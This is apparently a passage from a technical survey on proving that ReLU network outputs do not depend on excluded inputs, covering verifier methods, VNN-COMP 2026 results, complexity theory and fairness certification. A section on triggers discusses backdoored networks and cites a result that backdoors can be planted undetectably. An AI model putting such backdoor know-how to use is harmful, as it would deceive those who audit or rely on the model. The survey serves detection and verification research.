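Branch and bound removes these errors by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first tries to prove the property with quick bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can usually get a candidate counterexample from them, which it runs through the real network. If the candidate violates the property, the search ends with a refutation. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU and considers positive and negative inputs to it separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. The verifier repeats the procedure on both cases until it has settled all of them or runs out of time.

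In the running example, the signs of *s* and *x* + *s* decide which ReLUs are active. Since *x* is never negative here, *s* ≥ 0 implies *x* + *s* ≥ 0, which leaves three cases per copy:

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0 | x + s | 0 | s | 0 | x |
| s ≤ 0 and x + s ≥ 0 | x + s | 0 | 0 | −s | x |
| s ≤ 0 and x + s ≤ 0 | 0 | −x − s | 0 | −s | x |

Any case for the first copy can occur with any case for the second, so the product network has nine cases. The difference is *x* − *x* = 0 in each, which proves exact independence for these ranges.

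The verifier must keep the formulas as well as the ranges. In the first case, *x* + *s* lies between 0 and 2 and *s* between 0 and 1, so ranges alone would put *y* between −1 and 2. Even if the verifier could show that *y* lies between 0 and 1 in each copy, it could conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. To prove that the difference is 0, it needs the formulas, which show that both copies output the same *x*.

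All nine cases are necessary. Splitting the range of *s* in the original network can hide a dependence, as in the earlier example with a step between *s* = 1 and *s* = 2. The product network avoids this problem because it includes cases where *s* and *s*′ lie in different parts of the range. Fixing *s*′ at 0 would leave only three cases, because the second copy would then always output *x*.

Mixed-integer programming leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose optimiser. Suppose a ReLU has an input *z* between a negative number *l* and a positive number *r*, and output *h*. Its encoding adds a variable *a* that can only be 0 or 1:

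h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ r·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When *a* is 1, the second and fourth conditions force *h* to equal *z*. When *a* is 0, the first and third force *h* to be zero. The optimiser looks for the largest and smallest values of *D*, and if both are zero, it has proved independence.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver instead searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, here one in linear arithmetic. The formula describes both copies and requires *D* to be nonzero. Each ReLU becomes a choice between *z* ≥ 0 with *h* = *z* and *z* ≤ 0 with *h* = 0. If no values satisfy the formula, non-interference holds. Many solvers also record why a combination of choices failed. For example, once a solver finds that *x* ≥ 0, *s* ≥ 0 and *x* + *s* < 0 contradict each other, it can skip every other case that contains all three.

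In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU whose sign is undetermined. Exact independence is particularly demanding because the verifier has to keep splitting until every error in its bounds cancels or disappears. If it only has to prove that the output moves by at most 0.1, it can stop once its bounds fall below 0.1, even if they are still loose. If the network does depend slightly on *s*, the same work can still yield a useful bound. For the altered network y = x − 0.001 · ReLU(s), the nine cases show that the outputs differ by at most 0.001, and by exactly that much when, for example, *s* = 0 and *s*′ = 1.

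*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, shows how much splitting adds in practice. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately does not use splitting. It searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. Of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, it refuted 1,007 and proved 544. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines similar bounds with branch and bound, refuted 1,182 and proved 1,982. So splitting seems to matter much more for proofs than for refutations, though some of the gap must come from hardware, because α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a GPU and SuperSimple did not.

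### Following the difference between two runs

A verifier can also compute bounds on the difference between the two runs at each unit. Write Δ for the value in the first run minus the value in the second. The allowed inputs have Δ = 0 exactly, however wide their ranges are. If a layer receives *h* in one run and *h*′ in the other, then

(Wh + b) − (Wh′ + b) = W(h − h′),

so the biases cancel and the weights act on the difference alone. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and never grows faster than its input, so its output difference always lies between zero and its input difference.

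In the running example, Δ*s* lies between −2 and 2, so the difference in *x* + *s* does too, and so does Δh₁. The other three hidden units stay between 0 and 1 in each run, so their differences lie between −1 and 1. Adding these up puts the output difference between −5 and 5, the same as before. If *x* instead ranges from 0 to 1,000, separate ranges put each copy's output between −2 and 1,002, and the difference between −1,004 and 1,004. The tracked differences still give −5 to 5, because *x* contributes nothing to them.

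This technique grew out of differential verification, which compares two networks of similar structure on the same input. *NeuroDiff* (2020) criticised earlier methods for examining one network at a time or bounding the difference too loosely. It introduced tighter linear bounds on the difference between two ReLUs, and added symbolic variables for units where the difference bounds had accumulated large errors. Together these made verification faster by several orders of magnitude. When the weights differ, the difference after a layer has an additional term:

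Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′.

The verifier therefore needs ranges for the activations as well as their differences. For non-interference, this extra term appears only in the first layer of the rewired networks *A* and *B*.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that if the final bounds lie within ε, the two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε. It also gives a linear program for the weaker claim that the networks always choose the same top class. Applied to *A* and *B*, the first result corresponds to tolerance independence and the second to decision independence.

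For two runs of the same network, Boetius and Leue mention the Interleaving Twin Encoding, a specialised technique that connects each unit in one copy to its twin in the other. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how RaVeN, a more recent verifier, handles the difference at a ReLU. Suppose the input difference Δz lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *r*. RaVeN then bounds the output difference Δh by two straight lines:

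l(r − Δz)/(r − l) ≤ Δh ≤ r(Δz − l)/(r − l).

With *l* = −2 and *r* = 2, these lines allow Δh to be anything from −1 to 1 when Δz is zero, even though equal inputs must give equal outputs. RaVeN can tighten this range using information about the separate runs. For example, if the unit's input is negative in both runs, Δh is zero whatever Δz is.

Fukuda and colleagues' own verifier, SABRE, reduces the remaining error by splitting on whether a unit receives more or less input in the first run than in the second. Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether the unit is active in one particular run. Once the sign of the input difference, Δz, is known, the difference in the unit's output lies between 0 and Δz, and the linear bounds become exact for those two differences. In Fukuda and colleagues' tiny example network, splitting on the sign of one unit's input put the output difference between −0.15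 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of the corresponding difference put it between −0.067 and 0.15.

Trying a split on every difference would take too long, so SABRE estimates the benefit of each split from the dual of the linear program, a companion problem whose solution also bounds the output difference. This bound is a sum with separate terms for individual units, so it shows roughly how much each unit contributes to the looseness. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems involving ACAS Xu and several image classifiers. It solved more problems than existing branch-and-bound methods that split on individual units, and it was faster.

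SABRE gives up completeness, however, and the running example shows why. Suppose *s* ≥ *s*′. Then h₁ and h₃ are at least as large in the first run as in the second, and h₂ and h₄ are at most as large. Using only the ranges of the differences, we get

0 ≤ Δh₁ ≤ 2,  −1 ≤ Δh₂ ≤ 0,  0 ≤ Δh₃ ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ Δh₄ ≤ 0,

and the output difference lies between −2 and 3. The opposite case gives −3 to 2. A single split has therefore improved the bound from 5 to 3, but it has also fixed the sign of every difference in the hidden layer. There is nothing left to split on, and zero is still far away. A complete method must at some point also split on which units are active, as in the nine cases above.

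The tests also concerned a different property, global robustness, which compares any two inputs that differ by at most a small amount in every coordinate. Non-interference compares two runs whose allowed inputs are identical but whose excluded inputs can differ greatly. Difference tracking applies to both properties, but it can help most when the differences are small compared with the ranges, and an excluded input can vary across its whole range.

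### Ignoring decisions made with low confidence

The product network can also express requirements that apply only to some pairs of runs. A network that gives every pair of nearby inputs the same class can only ever give one class. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring agreement only when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs.

The network's confidence is the largest of its class probabilities. A softmax layer computes these from the scores *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, giving class *i* the probability

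exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

For a confidence threshold κ, the property requires that any two inputs meeting a stated closeness condition get the same class if the confidence on the first exceeds κ. If the condition lets a sensitive attribute change freely, the property is a fairness requirement. If it also requires all other attributes to be equal, the property is decision independence restricted to confident decisions.

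In the altered running example, the score for "yes" is *y* = x − 0.001 · ReLU(s) and the score for "no" is 0.5. Decision independence fails at *x* = 0.5005, where a change in *s* can move *y* across 0.5. Under the restriction with κ = 0.51, the requirement applies only if the two scores differ by at least ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Changing *s* moves *y* by at most 0.001, which is too little to reverse any such decision, so the network passes.

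The exponentials in softmax are a problem for verifiers built for linear arithmetic and ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues replaced softmax with linear bounds and proved how large the resulting error can be. They added the method to Marabou, an existing neural network verifier. The extended verifier found counterexamples and proved robustness and fairness properties on four networks trained on public datasets. By repeating the test with different thresholds, they could also search for the lowest confidence at which a network satisfies the property.

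This threshold is of little use unless the network's confidence is meaningful. Dividing all the scores by a large number leaves every decision unchanged but makes the probabilities more equal. If no input then reaches κ, the network satisfies the property trivially, however strongly its decisions depend on the excluded input. A proof of this kind should therefore be reported with the number of real decisions that exceed the threshold.

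### What current tools can do

Until recently, verifiers' common query language, VNN-LIB, allowed only one network with one input and one output. To state a property of two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging stops verifiers from reusing bounds across the copies, and that the merged file is not the one that will be deployed.

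Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, or several runs of one network. For the running example, non-interference looks like this, leaving out the line that states the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1,2])
  (declare-output B real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1,2])
  (declare-output D real [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
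(assert (and (>= A[0,1] -1.0) (<= A[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,1] -1.0) (<= C[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (== A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (!= B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

Positions 0 and 1 of each input hold *x* and *s*. The `equal-to` line specifies that both network declarations refer to the same model file. The last two lines require the runs to agree on *x* but differ in their output. A query describes a counterexample, so the network has non-interference on these ranges if the verifier shows that no values satisfy all the assertions. The type `real` lets the verifier calculate with real numbers, although the deployed network will round. A related declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues expect both `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` to make verification much more efficient, because the verifier can use them to determine when deductions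 about one network transfer to the other.

The 2026 competition was the first to use the new version, and four of its benchmarks exist only in this format. Two of the four are based on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and five outputs each. Ladner and colleagues had no description of either when they wrote their report, but judging by their names, one compares networks of the same structure and the other tests monotonicity. Each benchmark has 50 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

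| Tool | Isomorphic networks: proved | Isomorphic networks: refuted | Monotonicity: proved | Monotonicity: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 0 | 50 |

We can learn almost nothing about proofs from the monotonicity results, because all 50 properties turned out to be false. The results do show that five tools can find pairs of inputs that violate a two-run property. The other benchmark is more informative. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in it, and the next three tools solved between 32 and 40. This benchmark is also closer to non-interference, because the rewired networks *A* and *B* have the same structure and differ only in their first-layer weights. But it does not test non-interference itself, and a pair of ACAS Xu networks has only 600 hidden units in total.

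PyRAT's developers credit its results to "relational" zonotopes, sets that describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If two runs depend on the same unknown, its contributions can cancel when the verifier subtracts one run's value from the other's, as *x* does in the running example. Vibecheck came second in the competition overall. Its developers created it in two months, with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, doing most of the work.

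The NN4Sys benchmark, in the regular track, has larger networks, with 33,000 to 37 million parameters. They perform tasks in computer systems, such as estimating how many records a database query will return. Some of the problems require that a larger input lead to a larger output (monotonicity), which is a two-run property, while others only limit the network's error. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems, including every monotonicity problem. Vibecheck proved 184, but the results do not separate the two kinds.

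A proof from one of these tools is only as trustworthy as the tool. The competition accepts a claim of proof unless another entrant produces a working counterexample. None of the tools in the table lost points for an incorrect answer on the table's two ACAS Xu benchmarks. Across the regular track, however, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs as well as verdicts, so that a separate program could check the proofs.

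## How hard is it to decide whether an output depends on an input?

Branch and bound may have to consider twice as many cases for every extra ReLU. A cleverer method could be much faster on many networks, but complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that any method is fast on all of them.

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of their description, which for a network is mostly its list of weights. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning extra information with which a computer can confirm the answer in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula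 is true. A setting that makes the formula true is a certificate. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in co-NP, because a setting that makes the formula true confirms that the answer is no.

Wurm proved that deciding non-interference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. This means that the problem is in co-NP and that a computer can translate every other co-NP problem into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every co-NP problem, and would show that P = NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. A computer can still always find the answer eventually, which is not true of every such question about networks that run in a loop.

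### A short certificate for dependence

To show that non-interference is in co-NP, we need a short certificate for every network that lacks it. A pair of inputs with different outputs proves that a network lacks it, but the inputs are real numbers and might take too many digits to write down. *Revisiting Differential Verification* points out a flaw in earlier membership proofs for related problems.

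A safer certificate lists which ReLUs are on in each of the two runs, which output differs, and in which direction. Once these are fixed, both runs are linear, so a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether some pair of inputs fits the list. For the altered network y = x − 0.001 · ReLU(s), the certificate would list h₃ as on in the first run and off in the second.

Wurm derives this from a general theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. A ReLU network can be written as a formula of linear equations and inequalities whose length is proportional to the network's size. Checking whether such a formula holds for all values of its variables is in co-NP. Non-interference has this form because it must hold for all *u*, *v* and *v*′.

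### Turning a formula into a network

The other half of the proof translates satisfiability into a question about a network. It is enough to consider formulas made of clauses, each of which joins at most three variables or negated variables with "or". All the clauses must be true at once. A small example is

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not q).

The network has one input *z* for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Because the inputs can be any real numbers, the first layer converts them into truth values between 0 and 1:

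value of p = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

value of not p = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

The value of *p* is 0 up to *z* = ½, rises to 1 at *z* = 1 and stays there. The value of "not p" is its mirror image. The next layer adds up the values in each clause and caps the total *t* at 1 by computing ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1). If there are *m* clauses, the network finally outputs

ReLU(sum of the clause values − (m − 1)).

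When every input is 0 or 1, the sum counts the true clauses, so the output is 1 if all of them are true and 0 otherwise. Other inputs cannot give a larger sum than the best choice of 0s and 1s, because rounding each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise never lowers the sum. If a clause is false after rounding, every term in it had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause contributed nothing. Each of the other clauses contributed at most 1. For example, if *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.2, the clause values are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, which add up to 1. After rounding, two clauses are true, so the sum is 2.

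No assignment satisfies the example formula. The last clause requires *q* to be false, and the first two then require *p* to be both true and false. The network therefore outputs 0 for every input. If we remove the last clause, setting *q* to true satisfies the formula, and the network outputs 1 for that assignment. It still outputs 0 when every input is ½.

If every input is an excluded input, non-interference requires the output to be constant. The output is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so any algorithm that decides non-interference also decides unsatisfiability. The translation is fast and the resulting network is small. For example, a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with about 1,200 units. Restricting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 does not make the problem easier, because all the points used in the argument lie in that range.

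### Where the difficulty begins

The running example is not one of the hard cases. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, we can rewrite its output as

y = (x + s) + ½|x + s| − ½|x + s| − s − ½|s| + ½|s|.

The absolute values cancel and leave *x*. This method works for any network with a single layer of ReLUs and a plain sum as its output. Each absolute value bends the function along a line, or a hyperplane if there are more than two inputs, and bends in different places cannot cancel. After combining the terms that bend in the same place, the output is independent of *s* exactly when *s* appears in no remaining term. In the distance network, |x − s| remains, so the output depends on *s*. A computer can do this check in polynomial time.

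Tolerance independence is already hard to decide for such shallow networks. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network built from a graph, which is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each point, and its output is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. The smallest output is 0, when all inputs are equal. The largest is the greatest number of edges that can be separated by dividing the points into two groups. If every input is excluded, the output moves by at most ε exactly when no division separates more than ε edges. Deciding whether this holds is known to be co-NP-complete.

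Adding one more ReLU makes exact independence hard to decide too. If we subtract a number *c* from the sum and apply a ReLU to the result, the output is always 0 exactly when no division separates more than *c* edges. Exact independence is therefore easy to decide with one layer of ReLUs but co-NP-complete with two. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (2024)* shows that checking an upper limit on a single output, which is a one-run property, is co-NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

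### Is approximate independence harder?

Wurm remarks that the approximate version of non-interference, which is what people want for trained networks, is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than the exact version. This hierarchy classifies problems by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate in the question. NP and co-NP form the first level, where only one of the two occurs. At the second level, a question has the form "is there an *a* such that, for all *b*, ..." or the reverse.

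Tolerance independence, however, does not need a second level. Its condition begins "for all *u*, *v* and *v*′" and contains no "there is", so it is in co-NP by Wurm's general result. The same holds for decision independence. Results about pairs of networks are consistent with this. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks (2021)* shows that proving two ReLU networks equal to within ε is co-NP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* shows that finding an input to which they assign different classes is NP-complete.

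Wurm's remark is about a different property, which compares the outputs of two groups of inputs. For every input in the first group, there must be some input in the second group whose output is within δ, and the same must hold with the groups swapped. The two inputs do not have to agree on their allowed parts. This property could be useful in a privacy audit, because if two groups produce nearly the same set of outputs, no one can clearly tell from a single output which group its input came from.

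The distance network |x − s| shows how much this differs from tolerance independence. If *x* ranges from 0 to 1 and the two groups are the inputs with *s* = 0 and those with *s* = 1, both groups can produce any output from 0 to 1, so the network passes even with δ = 0. But at *x* = 0, changing *s* from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1. A network can also fail when its output doesn't depend on *s*. The running example always outputs *x*, but it fails for any δ below 2 if *x* lies between 0 and 1 in one group and between 2 and 3 in the other.

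Even for comparing groups, Wurm proved only that the problem is no harder than the second level. The claim that it is as hard as any problem at that level is a conjecture.

### Triggers and uncertain weights

Some related questions do belong to the second level. A backdoored network behaves normally unless some of its inputs, such as a small patch of pixels, take particular values, called a trigger, that force it to choose a certain class. A trigger exists if some setting of the patch makes the network choose that class regardless of all the other inputs. Wurm proved that deciding whether one exists is complete for the second level when each input in the patch can take only finitely many values.

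A verifier can test one candidate trigger at a time, but a patch of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Wurm's result implies that no scheme can always find the answer with only polynomially many calls to a verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most researchers consider unlikely. Wurm also describes a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, which shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

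If the trigger inputs can take any real value, the problem is still no harder than the second level, but Wurm's hardness proof fails. In the network built from a formula, an input of ½ gives both *p* and "not p" the value 0, so a search for triggers could use ½ to avoid choosing between true and false. Wurm suggests that a similar effect may explain why detectors that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted.

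Uncertain weights cause a different kind of difficulty. Radiation can corrupt a stored weight, and analog chips reproduce weights only approximately. Suppose each weight may lie anywhere in a small range, and we ask whether some choice of weights and inputs leads to a forbidden output. The equations are no longer linear, because they multiply unknown activations by unknown weights instead of by known numbers.

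Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class called the existential theory of the reals, which means it is equivalent in difficulty to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains NP and is probably larger. The result holds even if every unit uses the identity activation, although verifying such a network with fixed weights takes only polynomial time. Products appear in the equations because weights along a path multiply. For example, an input of 1 that passes through two connections in a row with weights *p* and *q* becomes *pq*, and requiring this to equal 1 forces *q* to be 1/*p*.

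The problem remains hard when the ranges are narrower, even if their width shrinks as the network grows. The proof needs some weights to be shared by two connections, as in convolutional networks, and Wurm leaves open the case where each connection has its own independent weight. The theorem also concerns forbidden outputs, so it does not settle how hard it is to prove independence for a whole range of weights. But it does imply that no mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size can express the problem it covers, unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP, so existing tools cannot easily be extended to handle it.

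The certificate for ReLU networks also does not work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because knowing which units are on no longer leaves a linear problem. Wurm observes that the lower bound carries over to other activation functions if one can build a network from them that is constant exactly when the original problem has no solution. For functions whose one-run problems are hard for the existential theory of the reals, including the usual sigmoids, non-interference is then at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers.

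For ReLU networks, the main results are:

| Question | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output independent of the excluded inputs, exactly, within ε or in its decision? | for all | co-NP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the output? | for all | co-NP-complete |
| Do all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie close together? | for all | co-NP-complete |
| Can a trigger with finitely many possible values fix the decision? | there is, for all | complete for the second level |
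| Do two groups of inputs produce nearly the same outputs? | for all, there is | at most the second level |
| Can a change in uncertain weights cause a forbidden output? | there is, with products of unknowns | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

### Numbers with finitely many digits

The results so far treat inputs and activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with a limited number of bits. Limited precision makes the certificate simpler. If the network's weights are already stored in a given format, a pair of inputs in that format is short, and a computer can check it by running the network twice, so exact independence stays in co-NP. Limited precision does not make the problem easy, because the network built from a formula needs only simple fractions and enough bits to count the clauses.

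Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, studied whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given set, a question about a single run of the network. This problem is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and the output set, as it is for exact arithmetic. Wurm cites the paper for a harder case, which is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result requires a specification that can refer to individual bits and a number format that is part of the problem rather than built into the weights.

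The second condition matters because a problem can specify a million-bit format in only seven digits, so a single input may be vastly longer than the problem's description. If the weights are already in the given format, the problem remains NP-complete even when specifications refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues therefore attribute the added difficulty to the more expressive specifications rather than to rounding.

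### Networks with few inputs

Having few inputs helps if the network is also shallow. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that divides the input space into regions on which the network is linear and solves a linear program in each. For *d* inputs and at most *n* units in each of *h* hidden layers, the running time is about *n* to the power *hd*, times a polynomial. Applied to the product network, the method can decide tolerance independence by finding the largest output, or exact independence by checking whether the output is always zero.

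A network with one allowed input, one excluded input and a single layer of 500 ReLUs has a product network with three inputs and 1,000 ReLUs. A thousand planes divide three-dimensional space into at most about 167 million regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. With ten inputs instead of three, the maximum number of regions exceeds 10²³.

Froese and colleagues also show that the number of inputs, *d*, probably has to appear in the exponent of the running time. They translate the search for a clique, a set of *k* points in a graph that are all joined to each other, into the question of whether a network with one hidden layer and only *k* inputs ever has a positive output. An algorithm that answered this question in time equal to some function of *d* times a fixed power of the network's size would find cliques faster than most researchers think possible.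 The same limit applies to deciding whether an output is exactly independent of an input. If a network computes *f*(*x*), we can add an input *t* and change the output to ReLU(*f*(*x*) − |*t*|). If *f* is never positive, the new output is always zero. If *f* is positive at some *x*, the new output at that *x* is positive for *t* = 0 and zero for large *t*, so it depends on *t*.

Having few inputs does not make the problem much easier if the network can have any number of layers. Deciding whether the output is ever positive is then NP-hard even when the network has only one input.

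### What the refuted hypothesis affects

NP-completeness does not say how slow the best algorithm must be, so many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that satisfiability for formulas with three-part clauses and *n* variables requires time that grows at least like 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, is

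2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The hypothesis is not needed for the NP- and co-NP-completeness results above, or for the results on the second level and the existential theory of the reals, because all of them are proved by translating one problem into another.

The hypothesis had supported Froese and colleagues' claim that dividing the input space into regions is essentially the best possible method, because it let them rule out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to *d*. Their translation from cliques still shows that *d* probably belongs in the exponent, but it no longer shows how fast the exponent must grow.

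A new assumption could restore the stronger bound. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes Stefan Szeider's proposal to assume directly that a certain clique problem on a *k*-by-*k* grid has no substantially faster algorithm. The exponent in the running time for finding a clique of size *k* would then have to grow in proportion to *k*. Because Froese and colleagues' network has one input for each point of the clique, their bound for one hidden layer would follow again.

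Brunner and colleagues instead propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990 and which the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out satisfiability algorithms that run in time 2^(*L*^*c*) on formulas of length *L*, for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. Wurm's network is roughly as large as the formula it comes from, so under this hypothesis no complete method can decide exact independence in time 2^(*L*^0.99) for every network of size *L*.

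The new algorithms do not speed up verifiers in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm (2026)* estimates that algorithms of the type it analyses have no advantage on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### Trained networks and random noise

Co-NP-completeness makes a fast algorithm for every network unlikely, but we can infer little from it about networks trained on data. The hard networks above come from formulas and graphs, and trained networks may have structure that makes proofs easier. α,β-CROWN's complete success on the large NN4Sys networks is some evidence of this. Still, trained networks are not guaranteed to be easy, and a network's size alone is not enough to predict how hard its proof will be.

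The difficulty of exact verification probably does not depend on precisely chosen weights. Soltanalian considered what happens when independent random noise is added to every weight and bias of any chosen network. Soltanalian proved that no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every original network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt. The result holds for networks with a single hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

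The proof uses formulas in which either all the clauses can be true at once or at most nine-tenths of them can. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. The resulting network's maximum output is well above a threshold for one kind and well below it for the other, and its distance from the threshold grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise grows at the same rate but is almost always smaller than this distance, so the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8) for *m* clauses.

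This theorem concerns a limit on the output rather than exact independence, and exact independence can be much more sensitive to noise. In the running example, random changes to the weights would almost certainly stop the absolute values from cancelling, so the output would depend on *s*. Independence can survive small noise if it arises in another way, for example because a ReLU on the only path from *s* stays off by a wide margin. Soltanalian claims only that random noise does not make every network easy to verify, not that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

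## Can a decision be proved not to depend on a person's protected attribute?

A lender that must ignore gender can leave it out of the model's inputs, and the network's structure is then enough to prove that the output does not depend on it. But some models need the attribute for certain decisions. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a credit model that should ignore age up to a threshold but take it into account above it. A proof must then show that a network that receives age, and could use it, ignores it up to the threshold.

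Anti-discrimination laws protect attributes such as race, sex and age. Several research groups have tried to prove decision independence with one of these as the excluded input, mostly for networks trained on four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 32,561 | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
| Bank Marketing | 45,000 | whether a customer will take out a term deposit |
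| German Credit | 1,000 | whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | how likely an offender is to reoffend |

### One property, several names

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) defines a network as individually fair if changing only an input's protected attributes never changes its predicted class. This is decision independence from the protected attributes. The definition covers every combination of attribute values within the stated ranges, including combinations that don't appear in the data.

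Urban and colleagues call the same property causal fairness, and other papers call it dependency fairness. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes it as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. The original definition of counterfactual fairness uses a causal model, in which changing a person's gender can also change other inputs that gender influences. The verifiers discussed here instead hold all other inputs fixed.

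"Individual fairness" can also mean, more broadly, that similar people should get similar treatment. The verifier in *CertiFair* checks a version of this in which all similar individuals must get the same class. Biswas and Rajan's version, ε-fairness, lets some unprotected attributes differ slightly between the two people being compared, for example age by five years.

Requiring the same decision even when the two people also differ slightly in age makes the requirement much stricter, because small differences add up, as they do for robustness. If a 20-year-old man must get the same decision as an otherwise identical 25-year-old woman, and she must get the same decision as a 30-year-old man, and so on, then the decision cannot depend on age either.

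### Every network fails somewhere

Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, uses the two-copy construction described earlier. It uses an SMT solver to search for two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but get different classes. Decision independence is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Biswas and Rajan ran the solver on 25 networks, none with more than about 300 hidden units, and it settled only one of them, even with up to 30 hours for each.

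Fairify makes the problem easier in two steps. It first cuts the ranges of the attributes into pieces, 510 for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult Census. The protected attributes in these tests had so few values that Fairify did not need to cut their ranges, so no pair was split between pieces.

Fairify then simplifies the network separately for each piece. If bound propagation shows that the input to a ReLU is never positive there, the unit always outputs zero and Fairify removes it. If the input is never negative, Fairify keeps the unit but drops the ReLU, which would not change the input. If the bounds don't settle whether a unit can be active, Fairify uses the solver to check, one layer at a time. In one Adult Census piece, this simplification removed 86 per cent of the units, and the solver found a counterexample in 21 seconds.

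If the solver still cannot settle a piece within 100 seconds, Fairify also removes units that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and seem unimportant based on the size of their values. Removing them can change the network's decisions, so the resulting proof holds only for the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the smaller network instead of the original.

With a limit of 30 minutes per network, Fairify found counterexamples in 19 of the 25 networks. With twice the time and smaller pieces, it found them in three of the remaining six. It certified none of the 25. The closest to being certified was a German Credit network with 10 hidden units, for which Fairify proved the property on 199 of the 201 pieces and found counterexamples in the other two.

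Kim and colleagues later found counterexamples for all 25 networks and for seven new ones. For some of the 25, the counterexamples were for a different protected attribute. They also gave the verifier α,β-CROWN a merged network containing two copies of the original, and it found counterexamples within seconds.

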